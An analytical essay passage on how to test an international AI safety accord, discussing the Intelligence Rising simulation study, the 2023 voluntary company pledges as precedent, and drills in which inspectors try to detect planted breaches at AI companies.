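Strategy games give players richer choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reviews 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, which facilitators ran over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies, choosing research and policy moves over several rounds as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators found that races tended to destabilise the situation and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

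These findings come from what the facilitators noticed, without a control group, and the designers' beliefs about AI shaped the rules. The games therefore can't establish how likely a real race is to end badly. Even if an arrangement had survived all 43 sessions, and each had been a fair and independent trial, its true failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent. Games are more useful for finding moves that a proposal's drafters overlooked. Organisers could test the fourth and fifth criteria by secretly telling one team to cheat, or by replacing the head of the leading company halfway through.

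An advantage of testing an arrangement against history is that the people involved faced real stakes. The nearest precedent for the accord is the set of voluntary safety pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger observes that those companies also promised layers of protection, and that by their own accounts the early-warning systems had failed by 2026. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that the Biden administration had never thought pledges would be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump overrode.

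But a single precedent can't show that pledges caused the failure, because the models also became far more capable in those three years. The answer can also depend on which precedent is chosen. Supporters of the accord can point to banks, which routinely use independent auditors. Critics can reply that banking regulators have legal powers if an audit goes badly, and Sanger notes that drug companies can't approve their own drugs. The critics' comparison is closer on the fourth criterion, because the accord creates no regulator with such powers.

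Small-scale trials come closest to measuring whether an arrangement works. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successor can show how much such a rule burdens a company, but not whether rivals would accept it. Companies could test monitoring by letting a small team plant harmless breaches, such as an undeclared training run, without warning the inspectors. If the inspectors found 18 out of 20, the true detection rate would probably lie between 68 and 99 per cent. The dates of discovery would also show whether the inspectors took closer to one month or six to find the breaches.

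A successful drill wouldn't prove that inspectors could catch a company determined to deceive them. Staff who plant a breach for practice have no reason to destroy records or bribe an auditor, while a company on the verge of winning the race might do both. Inspectors could make the drills harder by asking rival companies to design the breaches, since rivals know where a breach is likely to be hidden and would benefit from exposing a weakness.
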